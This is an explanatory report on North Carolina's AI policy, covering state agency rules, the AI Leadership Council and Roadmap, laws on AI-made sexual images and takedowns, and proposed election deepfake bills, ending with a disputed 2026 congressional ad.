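# North Carolina's AI policy: rules for state agencies, deepfake laws and the attorney general's task force

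## Who sets AI policy in North Carolina, and what rules bind state agencies?

North Carolina's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from several sources that differ in legal force. Executive rules govern how state agencies choose and use AI tools. Criminal statutes cover some sexual images made with AI. The attorney general runs an AI task force with Utah's attorney general. Legislators have also proposed bills on political advertising and chatbots, but none had become law by autumn 2026.

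Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new content, including text, images, video or computer code. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with software so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. The North Carolina General Assembly's *House Bill 375* (2025), which has not become law, contains a similar definition of a deepfake.

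Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, directs the executive agencies and can issue orders to them. Only the General Assembly, the state legislature, can make law, and Republicans controlled both of its chambers going into the election of November 3, 2026. They held 30 of the 50 Senate seats, the three-fifths needed to override a veto, according to Ballotpedia's *North Carolina State Senate elections, 2026*. In the House they were one vote short of three-fifths, according to the law firm Williams Mullen (2026), so Stein's veto would stand if every House Democrat backed him. Members elected in November take their seats in January 2027, so these seat counts applied to all the AI bills of 2025 and 2026.

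Voters elect the attorney general and the state treasurer separately from the governor, so Governor Stein cannot simply tell them what to do about AI, and both have acted on it independently. ABC News' *North Carolina Democrats find electoral success further down the ballot* reported that Republicans won five of the ten statewide executive offices in 2024.

### The AI Framework

The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (NCDIT) sets technology policy for state agencies. Its *North Carolina State Government Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated August 21, 2024 (some secondary accounts wrongly give 2023), is the base document for AI. The framework covers any AI system that could affect residents' rights, opportunities or access to state services, whether the agency built it, bought it or found it in another product. It does not cover predictive text in a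 word processor or traffic-based rerouting on a map.

The Framework takes its definition of "State agency" from the state's information technology statute. In LegalFix's copy, *Section 143B-1320*, the term includes every state agency, board and officer, but not the legislature, the courts or the University of North Carolina. A separate subsection exempts certain bodies from the statute. The newer text in the North Carolina General Assembly's *G.S. 143B-1320* adds the state auditor, the Board of Elections, the Highway Patrol, the community colleges office and the Department of State Treasurer to that list. Exempt bodies can opt in to NCDIT's programs in writing. Since NCDIT's authority comes from the same statute, the Framework does not seem to bind these bodies unless they opt in.

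Agencies that are covered must follow seven principles:

- **Human-centered:** people oversee all development, deployment and use of AI.
- **Transparency and explainability:** the agency gives plain-language notice to anyone the system may affect, including how it contributes to outcomes.
- **Security and resiliency:** staff test a system before deployment and monitor it afterward.
- **Data privacy and governance:** privacy is the default, with controls on who can reach the data.
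- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers consult the communities concerned and control for bias.
- **Auditing and accountability:** agencies document their safeguards and train the staff responsible.
- **Workforce empowerment:** staff get training and opportunities to use AI well, which is closer to an aspiration than a rule.

Each agency also "must" keep an inventory of its AI tools, who uses them and why, but only "should" report it to NCDIT at least once a year. Agencies must assess risk using the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework has four parts: *govern* (settling who is responsible), *map* (describing the system's purpose and setting), *measure* (testing the system) and *manage* (acting on the risks found). This work starts before deployment and continues for as long as the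 tool is in use.

North Carolina is typical in these respects. *Beyond Generation* (2026), from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), found that 88 percent of states had AI use policies or similar guardrails and 84 percent kept inventories.

### Public generative AI tools

Chatbots that any employee can open in a browser have separate rules from versions the state has licensed and vetted. NCDIT first issued guidelines for these public tools in 2024 (Digital Government Hub, *Use of Publicly Available Generative AI*, 2024). In February 2026 it issued a binding policy, *Use of Publicly Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it revised that April.

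Under the policy, employees may enter into an AI tool only data that the state classifies as public, which includes a final press release but not a draft. Entering state code requires prior approval from the agency's chief information officer and security liaison. Employees must finish any required training and register with a state email address, and they may not download the tool to a state device without special approval. Violations can lead to dismissal, a civil suit or prosecution.

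The policy has no rule on checking the chatbot's output. NCDIT's guidance, *What is Publicly Available Generative AI?*, advises employees to verify output independently and disclose when AI substantially drafted a document. Publishing an unchecked paragraph from ChatGPT therefore departs from guidance, whereas an employee who pastes a confidential file into it risks their job under the policy.

### Executive Order 24

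On September 2, 2025, Stein signed the North Carolina Governor's Office's *Executive Order No. 24* (2025), which created an organization in addition to these rules.

The AI Leadership Council advises the governor and state agencies. The governor appoints all its members, who number at least 25 and include four legislators. The secretaries of NCDIT and Commerce co-chair the council, and its recommendations need a two-thirds vote. The first recommendations were due on June 30, 2026, and an annual report is due by June 30 each year.

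The AI Accelerator, inside NCDIT, writes the state's AI definitions, governance framework and risk-assessment method. It also speeds up adoption by picking and piloting agencies' ideas, which can conflict with its governance role. It must publish an inventory of high-risk uses and a yearly report on its results.

Each Cabinet agency must form an AI oversight team of at least four people. Each also had to propose at least three uses of AI within 180 days (by March 1, 2026). Participation is optional for agencies outside the Cabinet. The order sets no other numerical targets for agencies, including for reviewing the tools they already have.

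Teena Piccione led NCDIT when the council first met and was still secretary in February 2026. By the council's April meeting, Nate Denny had succeeded her. I-Sah Hsieh, the deputy secretary for AI and policy, presented the state's AI plans at the first meeting and helped run the later ones.

### A benefits chatbot, step by step

A Cabinet department might want a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits. The state's Division of Employment Security launched a chatbot for unemployment claims in 2025, according to the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap*.

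The Framework applies because the chatbot affects access to a state service. The department's oversight team can take the idea to the Accelerator for a pilot. Staff complete a Privacy Threshold Analysis, a screening step that NCDIT's *AI Assessments* describes as a way to find privacy and security risks. They also complete a fuller privacy impact assessment if the project needs one.

Staff then complete a longer form, NCDIT's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2026). They describe the alternatives they rejected, who makes the relevant decisions now, where the data come from and what notice residents will get. They also record any fairness testing, whether a human stays involved and what would trigger a new assessment. NCDIT's privacy office scores each of the four sections from 0 to 10.

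If the chatbot scores 8 for governance, 7 for system and data mapping, 5 for testing and 6 for monitoring, its total is 26. A total from 21 to 35 means moderate risk and approval with mitigations. A total of 20 or less means rejection, and 36 or more means approval without mitigations.

The form's four sections are worth ten points each, for a total of 40, yet the top band runs to 50. More seriously, the form has a second scale that can conflict with the total, and no rule for deciding which rating applies. The second scale rates potential impact, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the use is, and one "high" makes the whole system high-risk. If residents type in health details or tax information, the chatbot could be high-risk on that scale but still get a total that suggests lower risk because its paperwork is good.

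If the project passes, the state chief privacy officer and three other officials sign the form. The department must then notify users, add the chatbot to its inventory, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off. Even after a successful pilot, any purchase must still go through standard procurement, according to NCDIT's *Approval & Participation*.

### The Strategic Roadmap

The council adopted its Roadmap on June 9, 2026, and Stein announced it on July 1. It has 17 goals under three headings (protect, prepare and transform) and 25 recommendations. Every recommendation has at least one named owner and a completion date, the latest in December 2028, but none has a dollar figure. In their covering letter, Denny and Commerce Secretary Lee Lilley wrote that most would require the state to realign existing funding and that others would need new money.

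These are among the more concrete ones:

| Recommendation | Owners | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards that AI tools must meet before deployment | NCDIT | September 2026 |
| Public reporting of high-risk uses and selected others that affect residents, with a channel for feedback | NCDIT, agency oversight committees | December 2026 |
| No final benefits decisions by AI, and disclosure of any AI in eligibility work | NCDIT | March 2027 |
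| A package of policies on child safety, privacy and fraud against older people | Governor's Office, General Assembly | March 2027 |
| An AI liaison in each Cabinet agency, spending at least half their time on oversight | Office of State Human Resources, agency leaders | December 2027 |
| A standard for verifying that official communications are authentic | NCDIT, agency communications teams | March 2028 |

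NCDIT can do much of its share by changing policy, but the package for the 2027 session needs legislators' votes. The council's attendance record is discouraging because its two members from the Republican leadership, Representative Jake Johnson and Senator Todd Johnson, missed all four full meetings, the first of which is recorded in the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). Jake Johnson does, however, co-chair the legislature's technology oversight committee, which heard a briefing on the state's AI work in February 2026, according to Carolina Journal's *IT oversight meeting focuses on broadband, AI, cyber risks* (2026). The General Assembly has also formed a bipartisan AI Caucus, according to NCDIT's *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026).

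The vote to adopt was 16 to 1. Hannah Drummond, vice president of the state AFL-CIO, a labor federation, cast the only vote against. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day do not record her reason, but jobs had been the main point of disagreement. One side worried that discouraging AI layoffs would hold back business, while the other wanted residents to have a say in which technologies are used. Members also warned that giving a recommendation too many owners could slow it down, and they agreed that many of the deadlines were too late.

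The council's April discussion influenced some parts of the Roadmap more than others. Members had insisted that liaisons needed real authority, and the Roadmap includes that. They had also called for clear human appeals when AI makes determinations about residents, according to the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for April. The Roadmap includes a ban on final benefits decisions by AI and "pathways to raise concerns", but no appeal procedure.

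In September 2026, the month the minimum standards were due, NCDIT announced AI Governance Playbook. NCDIT's *Secure State AI Use* lays out its seven steps:

1. Identify possible uses.
2. Quantify the risk of each one.
3. Complete a risk profile and the privacy reviews.
4. Get the appropriate approval.
5. Record the use in an inventory, with quarterly submissions to NCDIT.
6. Mitigate the risks with security, privacy and governance controls.
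7. Monitor the tool after deployment.

Quarterly reporting would be stricter than the Framework's annual minimum. But NCDIT said it was "preparing to launch" the Playbook, and in mid-November its AI page featured the Accelerator and the Roadmap, with no sign that the Playbook was in force.

### What agencies have done with AI

The Accelerator pairs agencies with companies and universities for 60 days to build and test a tool, at no charge to the agency. Early on, Carolina Public Press' *AI solutions target of NC government acceleration* found that no projects appeared to be under way. By February 2026 a dozen agencies had submitted proposals, and officials told legislators that some projects were already saving staff time. The program has since won a national award, as has an NCDIT team working with the Division of Marine Fisheries. These awards are not evaluations of the projects, and the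 claim of saved time came from the people running the program. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that states lag most in measuring what their AI projects achieve.

The best-documented trial outside the governor's program is a 12-week pilot of ChatGPT that State Treasurer Brad Briner began with OpenAI in March 2025. Two teams took part, and Briner barred the use of private personal data. He planned to measure whether audits went faster and whether his office made progress on $1.4 billion in unclaimed property (WFAE, 2025).

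North Carolina Central University produced a 48-page evaluation of the treasurer's AI pilot, and Carolina Journal's *NC treasurer expands AI use after strong pilot results* reports encouraging but tentative findings. About 71 percent of sentiment about the tool was very positive. Employees estimated that it saved them 15 to 30 minutes a day in the first survey and about 30 to 60 minutes in the last. These are workers' own estimates, from two teams, and they don't resolve Briner's questions about audits and property. The university was also not fully independent, since it already hosted training academies led by OpenAI.

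On April 13, 2026, the N.C. Department of State Treasurer (2026) announced that it was extending AI to the whole department. The State Employees Association called the effect on workers "a great unknown", according to NC Newsline's *North Carolina Treasurer’s office expands use of AI throughout the agency* (2026). The Framework does not cover this rollout unless Briner opts in, because the newer statute exempts the treasurer's department.

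### Enforcement

The main objection to these rules is that the executive branch wrote them, enforces them and can drop them. Executive Order 24 ends on December 31, 2028, or sooner if a governor rescinds it, although the Accelerator may continue. The Framework creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and agencies carry it out only as funds allow. A resident misled by the benefits chatbot, for example, could not sue under the Framework alone over a missing notice. NCDIT writes the standards, scores the assessments, receives the inventories and runs the program that promotes adoption. Legislators can question its officials, but AI tools don't need approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

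North Carolina's AI inventory, like New York's, depends on agencies reporting their own uses, which can fail badly. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported a use that could directly affect the public in that state's first inventory, and that several high-profile programs were missing.

There is still a decent case for flexible rules. NCDIT revised its generative AI policy ten weeks after issuing it, to match new data classifications and to confirm that agencies may set stricter rules. Changing a statute would have meant waiting for the legislature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *What States Can Learn from North Carolina's Approach to Securing Government* praised the state for this capacity to learn and adapt. The Framework has also outlasted one governor, since NCDIT published it under Roy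 Cooper and Stein then built on it. Both are Democrats, however, so this is weak evidence of the Framework's durability.

The need to update rules quickly is a good reason to keep scoring rubrics and lists of banned apps out of statute. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a resident's rights to notice and to a human appeal, which won't need rewriting every time AI models improve. A short statute could establish those two rights and leave the rest to NCDIT. Without one, the public list of high-risk uses is important because it would let outsiders compare what agencies report with what they run. Executive Order 24 requires the list, and the Roadmap calls for wider public reporting by December 2026, but NCDIT's assessments page still describes the list's publication as a future step.

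## Which AI-made sexual images are illegal?

The rules for agencies are mostly executive policy, but North Carolina's limits on AI-made sexual images are statutes that bind everyone in the state. Most date from 2024. Before then, the laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the statutes call "sexual exploitation of a minor", applied only when a real child had taken part in sexual activity.

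On December 8, 2017, the state Supreme Court held in *State v. Fletcher* that a charge of first-degree sexual exploitation required the minor to have actually engaged in sexual activity. The defendant was charged over images of his teenage stepdaughter, which he said he had edited to show something that never happened. The prosecutor told jurors that editing made no difference. By that reasoning, a person who altered a newspaper photograph of a child at a tennis match to look sexual would also be producing child pornography. Justice Ervin, writing for the court, rejected the prosecutor's argument, but the conviction stood because the error did not prejudice the defendant, according to Justia's summary of the case.

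In a footnote, the court left open whether edited images could support second- or third-degree charges, so the gap was certain only for the first-degree offense. Edits like these also took some skill at the time. An expert witness testified that Fletcher was an advanced Photoshop user. Someone using a generative AI tool needs only a photograph or a written prompt.

In September 2023 Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, and the attorneys general of the other 49 states wrote to Congress. They asked it to set up an expert commission on how AI can be used to exploit children, and to extend federal CSAM restrictions explicitly to AI-made images. Stein also helped to draft North Carolina's House Bill 591, according to his statement in Legal Newsline's *North Carolina passes bill addressing AI-related sex crimes*.

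The bill's sponsor, Republican Representative Ted Davis, had already moved its original language into another bill that became law, and he agreed to let the Senate replace the text with "Modernize Sex Crimes". The Senate then passed it 44 to 0, Carolina Journal reported, and the House vote was also unanimous.

### What the 2024 law changed for images of children

The bill became S.L. 2024-37, which applies to offenses committed on or after December 1, 2024. The law also makes changes unrelated to AI, such as banning child sex dolls, according to the legislative staff's summary, the North Carolina General Assembly's *H591* (2024).

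For images of children, the act widened the definition of "material" in the existing exploitation laws to include computer-generated depictions made or modified by means "such as algorithms or artificial intelligence". It also extended all three degrees of exploitation to material altered or created so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in sexual activity. Hyde's *Prosecuting the Simulacrum* explains that, in general, the first degree involves getting a minor to take part in sexual activity for a performance or a recording, the second involves copying or distributing the material, and the third involves knowingly possessing it.

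An identifiable minor is someone who was under 18 when the material was made or when its source image was taken, and whom a viewer could recognize as an actual person by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. So someone who is now 30 would count if the source image was a childhood photograph. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is, but Hyde points out that without some evidence of the person's identity and the date of the photograph, they may struggle to prove that the image shows a real person under 18.

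The third change was a new offense, set out in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Obscene visual representation of sexual exploitation of a minor* (2024), or G.S. 14-190.17C. It applies to material that is obscene and depicts a minor engaging in sexual activity, and the minor need not exist. Producing, distributing or receiving such material, or possessing it with intent to distribute, is a Class E felony. Simple possession is a Class H felony, which is less serious, since North Carolina's felony classes run from A down to I. (A 2026 proposal would raise the penalties for AI images of minors.)

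All of these offenses require "sexual activity", and nudity alone does not always meet that test. The definition includes "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and the state Court of Appeals has defined "lascivious" as tending to arouse sexual desire. In *State v. Shelton* (2024), which the UNC School of Government summarizes, the court upheld a first-degree conviction over nude photographs of a girl. In *State v. Ligon* (2010), it found that a picture of a clothed child did not qualify. Neither case settles whether these offenses cover using an app to remove the clothes from an ordinary photograph of a teenager. The answer would depend largely on the pose and focus of the resulting image.

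### Images of adults, and threats

Adults get their main protection from a law that many people know as the revenge-porn statute. S.L. 2024-37 rewrote its definition of "image" to include a realistic depiction made with AI, if a reasonable person would believe that it shows an identifiable individual. The current text, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Disclosure of private images; civil action*, or G.S. 14-190.5A, requires prosecutors to prove all of the following:

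- The defendant knowingly disclosed the image, intending to coerce, harass, intimidate, demean, humiliate or cause financial loss to the person depicted, or to make others do so.
- Viewers can identify the person from the image or from information that came with it.
- The image shows the person's intimate parts or sexual conduct, or realistically appears to.
- The person did not consent to the disclosure.
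- The defendant obtained, made or altered the image without consent, or knew or should have known that the person expected it to stay private.

This law covers plain nudity and protects people of any age, unlike the exploitation laws. An adult who breaks it commits a Class H felony. A first offense by someone under 18 is a Class 1 misdemeanor.

The person depicted can also sue for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 for each day of the violation or $10,000, whichever is higher. A victim could recover at least $30,000 for an image that stays up for 30 days. Victims can seek punitive damages and legal fees too. They must sue within one year of first discovering the disclosure and within seven years of the most recent one. They can't use this law against a website for hosting an image that somebody else posted.

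S.L. 2024-37 also created the offense of sexual extortion, G.S. 14-202.7. A person commits it by threatening to disclose a private image, or refusing to delete one already disclosed, to force the victim or the victim's immediate family to do something against their will. The person must be trying to get more private images or something else of value. The offense also has an aggravated form.

### How far the Constitution lets the state go

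The First Amendment protects most images, including offensive ones, but the US Supreme Court has recognized separate exceptions for obscenity and CSAM.

Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex. States may ban the distribution of obscene works, but they may not punish someone merely for possessing them at home, because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects privacy there.

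The exception for CSAM has a different basis. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) let states ban distributing it even when it is not obscene, because making it abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended that reasoning to possession at home. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography that was not limited to obscene images. *Ferber* did not apply because nobody had abused a child to make these images.

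Together, the cases produce these rules:

| Image | Can a state ban distribution? | Can it ban possession at home? |
|---|---|---|
| A real child in sexual activity | Yes, obscene or not | Yes |
| A real child's photo, altered | Probably, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on it | Probably |
| An invented child, obscene | Yes | Doubtful, because of *Stanley* |
| An invented child, not obscene | No | No |

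North Carolina's identifiable-minor offenses fall in the second row. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether governments could ban altered images of real children, but it observed that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the material in *Ferber*. Hyde expects the offenses to survive constitutional challenges for similar reasons. That seems right, because a recognizable child suffers when such an image circulates, even if the sexual act never took place.

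The wider definition of "material" is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if prosecutors rely on it alone against images of invented children, because the older exploitation offenses do not require that the material be obscene. State courts would probably avoid the problem by reading those offenses narrowly. In 1986 the Court of Appeals interpreted "minor" in these statutes to mean a live person, which helped them survive a constitutional challenge.

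The possession part of G.S. 14-190.17C is the most vulnerable to legal challenge, as a recent federal case shows. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make obscene images of children who did not exist, and of sending some to a minor. They charged him with production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession. The district court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

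On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. In the opinion (Law.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026), the judges first rejected the government's arguments that *Stanley* did not apply because the offense involved interstate commerce and because *Stanley* covered only obscenity depicting adults. They replied that *Stanley* was based on the possession being in the home, and that the government was relying solely on possession there.

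The government also argued that banning possession would protect real children. It said offenders could use AI images to groom victims, and that viewing the images could make abuse seem normal. It also said a ban might shrink the market for real CSAM and would help in prosecutions where nobody can tell whether a child is real. The court found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of these arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*. That decision left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse, but the government had mostly repeated its old arguments, and the judges' own review of the research was inconclusive.

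The judges acknowledged that the argument about telling real children from invented ones has become much stronger since 2002, but lower courts can't overrule the Supreme Court's decisions just because the technology has changed. Two of the three judges joined a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for more guidance, and Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the court needs to clarify the law.

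*Anderegg* doesn't bind courts in North Carolina, but the federal law it concerned resembles the state's. Both laws cover obscene depictions of minors, even if the minors don't exist, and both punish simple possession. A defendant in North Carolina could therefore use most of Anderegg's argument.

The practical effect might be small, however, because few people possess an image without having made or received it. The Seventh Circuit left Anderegg's production charge in place. Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports that the Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. The court reasoned that obscene images are unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. The Fourth Circuit, which includes North Carolina, has also distinguished moving obscene material through commerce from merely possessing it.

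Because G.S. 14-190.17C covers production and receipt, prosecutors could often bring the more serious Class E charge instead. Oddly, the lesser charge is more open to challenge. The phrase "with intent to distribute" more naturally applies only to possession, though a defendant might argue that it also applies to production and receipt.

### Five cases

If a student uses AI to turn a classmate's yearbook photo into a picture of sexual activity, keeping or sharing the picture is a crime, whether or not it is obscene, because the classmate is an identifiable minor. If the picture shows only nudity, the exploitation charge depends on whether a court finds it lascivious. Even if the court does not, sharing the picture to humiliate the classmate would violate the private-images law, although a first offense by a student under 18 would be a misdemeanor.

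If an adult generates an image of a child who does not exist, and the image depicts sexual activity and is obscene, G.S. 14-190.17C applies, though there are constitutional doubts about applying it to possession at home. If the image isn't obscene, the state probably can't punish it. The case is harder if the model happens to produce a real child's face. The offense involving an identifiable minor could apply, because the definition doesn't require a source photograph, but prosecutors might struggle to show that the person who made the image knew the face was a real child's.

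**Sharing an altered image of an adult.** If a man posts a realistic fake nude of a former partner to embarrass her, his conduct closely fits the private-images law. The case is weaker if he posts it for fun or to attract paying subscribers, because the law requires an intent to harm her in one of the listed ways, and the list doesn't include a desire for profit. A jury could infer that he meant to humiliate her, but it wouldn't have to.

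Sexual extortion covers a threat to release a fake nude of someone unless she pays, even if the person making the threat never posts the picture. The main doubt is whether a fabricated picture counts as a "private image", since nobody took it in private. It probably does, because Stein named sextortion among the AI abuses that the bill would address, and the same act added AI-made depictions to the private-images law.

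Keeping an AI-made image that shows an identifiable minor in sexual activity is a crime, even if the image is never shared. If the image shows an adult, making it and keeping it private appears to be legal under these statutes. The private-images law defines "disclose" to include "reproduce", so copying the file might count as disclosure, but prosecutors would still have to prove an intent to harm.

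### Getting images taken down

A conviction doesn't necessarily remove an image from the internet. Section 2 of House Bill 805, enacted as S.L. 2025-84, addresses the removal of images from pornography sites. Stein vetoed the bill, which also covered the legal definition of biological sex and other disputed subjects. He supported the measures against sexual exploitation and objected to the rest. Legislators overrode the veto on July 29, 2025, according to Ungovr's *North Carolina*, and section 2 took effect on December 1, 2025.

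The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2025-84* (2025) covers sexually oriented businesses and sites where a substantial portion of the material is harmful to minors, so it applies to pornography platforms but generally not to mainstream social networks. A site must verify the age and written consent of everyone in a pornographic image before publishing it. If a depicted person who has not consented asks for removal, the site must remove the image within 72 hours and then block it and any edited versions from being reposted.

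The text never mentions AI, but its definition of "visual depiction" includes any "computer-generated image or picture", so a deepfake of an identifiable person seems to qualify. The consent rules are harder to apply to AI images because they require written consent to each sexual act the person performed while the image was being made, and the victim of a deepfake performed none. The separate requirement of consent to distribution still makes sense for deepfakes. If the person in the image is wholly invented, no one can sign the consent form or request removal as the image's subject.

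The attorney general can fine a site up to $10,000 a day for leaving up an image that violates the law, starting 24 hours after notifying it. A separate provision caps the fine for missing the 72-hour deadline at $5,000 a day, and the text doesn't specify which limit applies when both could. The depicted person can sue for the greater of $10,000 per image per day or actual damages, plus legal fees. One image left up for ten days could cost the site $100,000. Sites may argue that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what users post, overrides these penalties.

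Victims can also sue the user who uploaded the image, and they don't have to prove an intent to harm. This partly fills the gap that the private-images law leaves for people who post deepfakes for amusement or profit, but it applies only to the sites that S.L. 2025-84 covers.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 fills some of the gaps in state protection against intimate deepfakes, according to Recording Law's *North Carolina*. It gives social networks and other platforms built around users' posts 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule. The act also makes publishing such deepfakes a federal crime. For images of adults, prosecutors can show that publication caused harm instead of proving that the defendant intended it. Victims can't sue under the act, so someone whose image appears on a pornography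 site may want to use the federal law for its shorter removal deadline and the state law for damages.

### Charges so far

Local news organizations reported two North Carolina cases involving AI-made images of minors in the summer of 2026. In one, a teenager in Knightdale, near Raleigh, faced multiple sexual exploitation charges over images of teenage girls that he had allegedly altered with AI (Littlehales, 2026, *Teen boy used AI to create sexually explicit images of their daughters*). The alleged conduct is close to what the identifiable-minor offenses address. Before 2024, *Fletcher* would have ruled out at least some first-degree charges over such images.

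The other case, in WSOC-TV's *Former Kannapolis teacher charged with AI-generated child abuse materials* (2026), involves a former middle school teacher who allegedly had AI-generated CSAM. Both cases were accusations when the news organizations reported them. If the images in the Kannapolis case show recognizable children, possession is probably punishable even at home. If the children are invented, the defense could raise the constitutional argument that succeeded in *Anderegg*.

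## What limits are there on election deepfakes and chatbots?

North Carolina has no law on elections or chatbots comparable to its 2024 law on sexual images. According to Bitzer's *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (2026), it was one of 19 states with no rules on AI in political content in late October 2026. A campaign could release a realistic fake video of an opponent without telling viewers that AI had made it.

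Some general laws still apply. A candidate can sue for defamation over a false and damaging claim, and a realistic sexual fake of a candidate could violate the private-images law. According to *House Bill 1072*, by legislative staff attorneys Sammons and Churchill (2024), state election law also requires print, television and radio ads to name whoever paid for them. A sponsor who misrepresents that information commits a Class 1 misdemeanor. But the sponsor doesn't have to disclose the use of AI.

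Before the 2024 election, State Board of Elections spokesman Pat Gannon said AI had worsened the board's existing worries about false election information, according to WRAL. But without a statute on AI, the board has little to enforce and can't fine a campaign for leaving a label off a deepfake. The executive branch has offered voters advice instead. In a blog post on October 22, 2026, NCDIT gave advice on spotting political deepfakes and urged people to pause before sharing.

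### The election bills

Republican Representative Kevin Crutchfield said a deepfake of Donald Trump's voice had been used to criticize him during his own campaign, according to WFMY News 2. He became a sponsor of House Bill 1072, which would have required the sentence "This advertisement was created using artificial intelligence" on any political ad made even partly with AI. The requirement would have covered emails, texts, automated calls and social media. The House passed the bill 111 to 0 on June 27, 2024, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee, according to LegiScan's *NC H1072* (2024).

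One day earlier, the Senate had passed its own label requirement in Senate Bill 88 (BillSponsor, *North Carolina Senate Bill 88*, 2023). It covered only misleading ads in print, on television or on radio (Axios, *NC looks to regulate AI use in political ads*). The requirement was part of a larger and more partisan bill that would also have required signature checks on absentee ballots statewide. The watchdog group Common Cause North Carolina praised the AI provision but objected to other parts of the bill (WFAE, *A bill would require disclosing the use of AI in North Carolina*). The House never passed the Senate's bill, and neither chamber's label requirement became law.

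These are the main proposals since 2024:

| Bill | What it would cover | Rule | When it would apply | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 880 (2024) | Deceptive deepfakes of candidates or parties | Ban, unless labeled | 90 days before an election | Civil fine, usually up to $1,000 |
| House Bill 1072 (2024) | Any political ad made with AI | Label | Any time | Class 1 misdemeanor |
| Senate Bill 88 (AI provision, 2024) | Misleading print, television and radio ads made with generative AI | Label | Any time | Class 1 misdemeanor |
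| House Bill 375 (2025) | Deceptive deepfakes and other realistic, misleading media | Label | 90 days for deepfakes, any time for other misleading media | Class 1 misdemeanor, or a felony for repeat offenders |
| House Bill 934 (2025) | Deceptive deepfakes meant to harm someone or influence an election | Ban | Any time | Class 1 misdemeanor, plus damages |
| House Bill 1161 (2026) | Any use of AI in a political ad | Ban | Any time | Class 1 misdemeanor, plus ten times the ad's cost |

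Senate Bill 880, set out in the North Carolina General Assembly's *No Deepfakes in Election Communication* (2024), would have let the State Board of Elections fine violators up to $10,000 for a repeat offense and given the board $100,000 for enforcement. Candidates could have asked a court to stop a deepfake from circulating. The bill exempted satire and news coverage that made clear the material was false or in doubt.

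House Bill 375 uses much of that language, but its penalties are far harsher. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI/Ban Deceptive Ads* (2025), a second conviction within five years would be a Class A felony, the same class as first-degree murder. That may be a drafting mistake. The labeling rules are also clumsy, since a deepfake video might need one notice that AI generated it and another that someone manipulated it. Online ads would need a tamper-evident digital record of who made and edited them. The bill exempts satire, some news coverage and online services. It has not advanced since the House referred it to committee on March 13, 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *AI/Ban Deceptive Ads* (2025).

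House Bill 934 would ban only deepfakes that are intended to deceive and that a reasonable person would not recognize as false, according to its revised text, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025). It excludes satire, commentary and newsworthy work. The bill doesn't mention labels, but a prominent one would make deception harder to prove. Victims could sue for at least $10,000. The bill would also protect AI developers from liability for other people's deepfakes and from claims over errors that a licensed professional makes by relying on AI. It has been in the House Election Law Committee since May 6, 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025).

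House Bill 1161, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Omnibus Artificial Intelligence Protections* (2026), goes furthest. Its ban would extend to "writings", so a candidate who used ChatGPT to draft a campaign email could be committing a crime. An ad that cost $20,000 would bring a fine of $200,000, and a convicted campaign committee could not solicit donations for two years. Labeling the work or making a parody would be a defense for people outside a campaign, but not for campaigns. The House sent the bill to its Appropriations Committee on May 4, 2026.

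The three 2024 proposals failed when the session ended that December, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. Any later proposals that don't pass before the current two-year session ends will also lapse, and legislators would have to refile them in 2027.

### Two ads from 2026

The most disputed AI ad of the fall came from the race for western North Carolina's 11th Congressional District. The National Republican Congressional Committee paid for it, and Republican Jennifer Balkcom's campaign authorized it. The ad used what appeared to be AI to show her Democratic opponent, Jamie Ager, hosting a "drag queen barn dance". It began with footage from Ager's commercial, added a pride flag behind him and put drag queens in the crowd. It had no AI disclaimer.

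The ad cited an article about a 2019 festival at Ager's farm. But Bitzer reported that one of the people depicted in the ad said she had never met Ager, and that his campaign denounced the ad. A false scene based on a real event is harder to judge than a wholly invented one, because viewers might mistake it for footage of the event, while the ad's makers could call it exaggeration or satire. It is also uncertain whether a state label law would have applied, because federal campaign-finance law overrides many state rules in congressional races.

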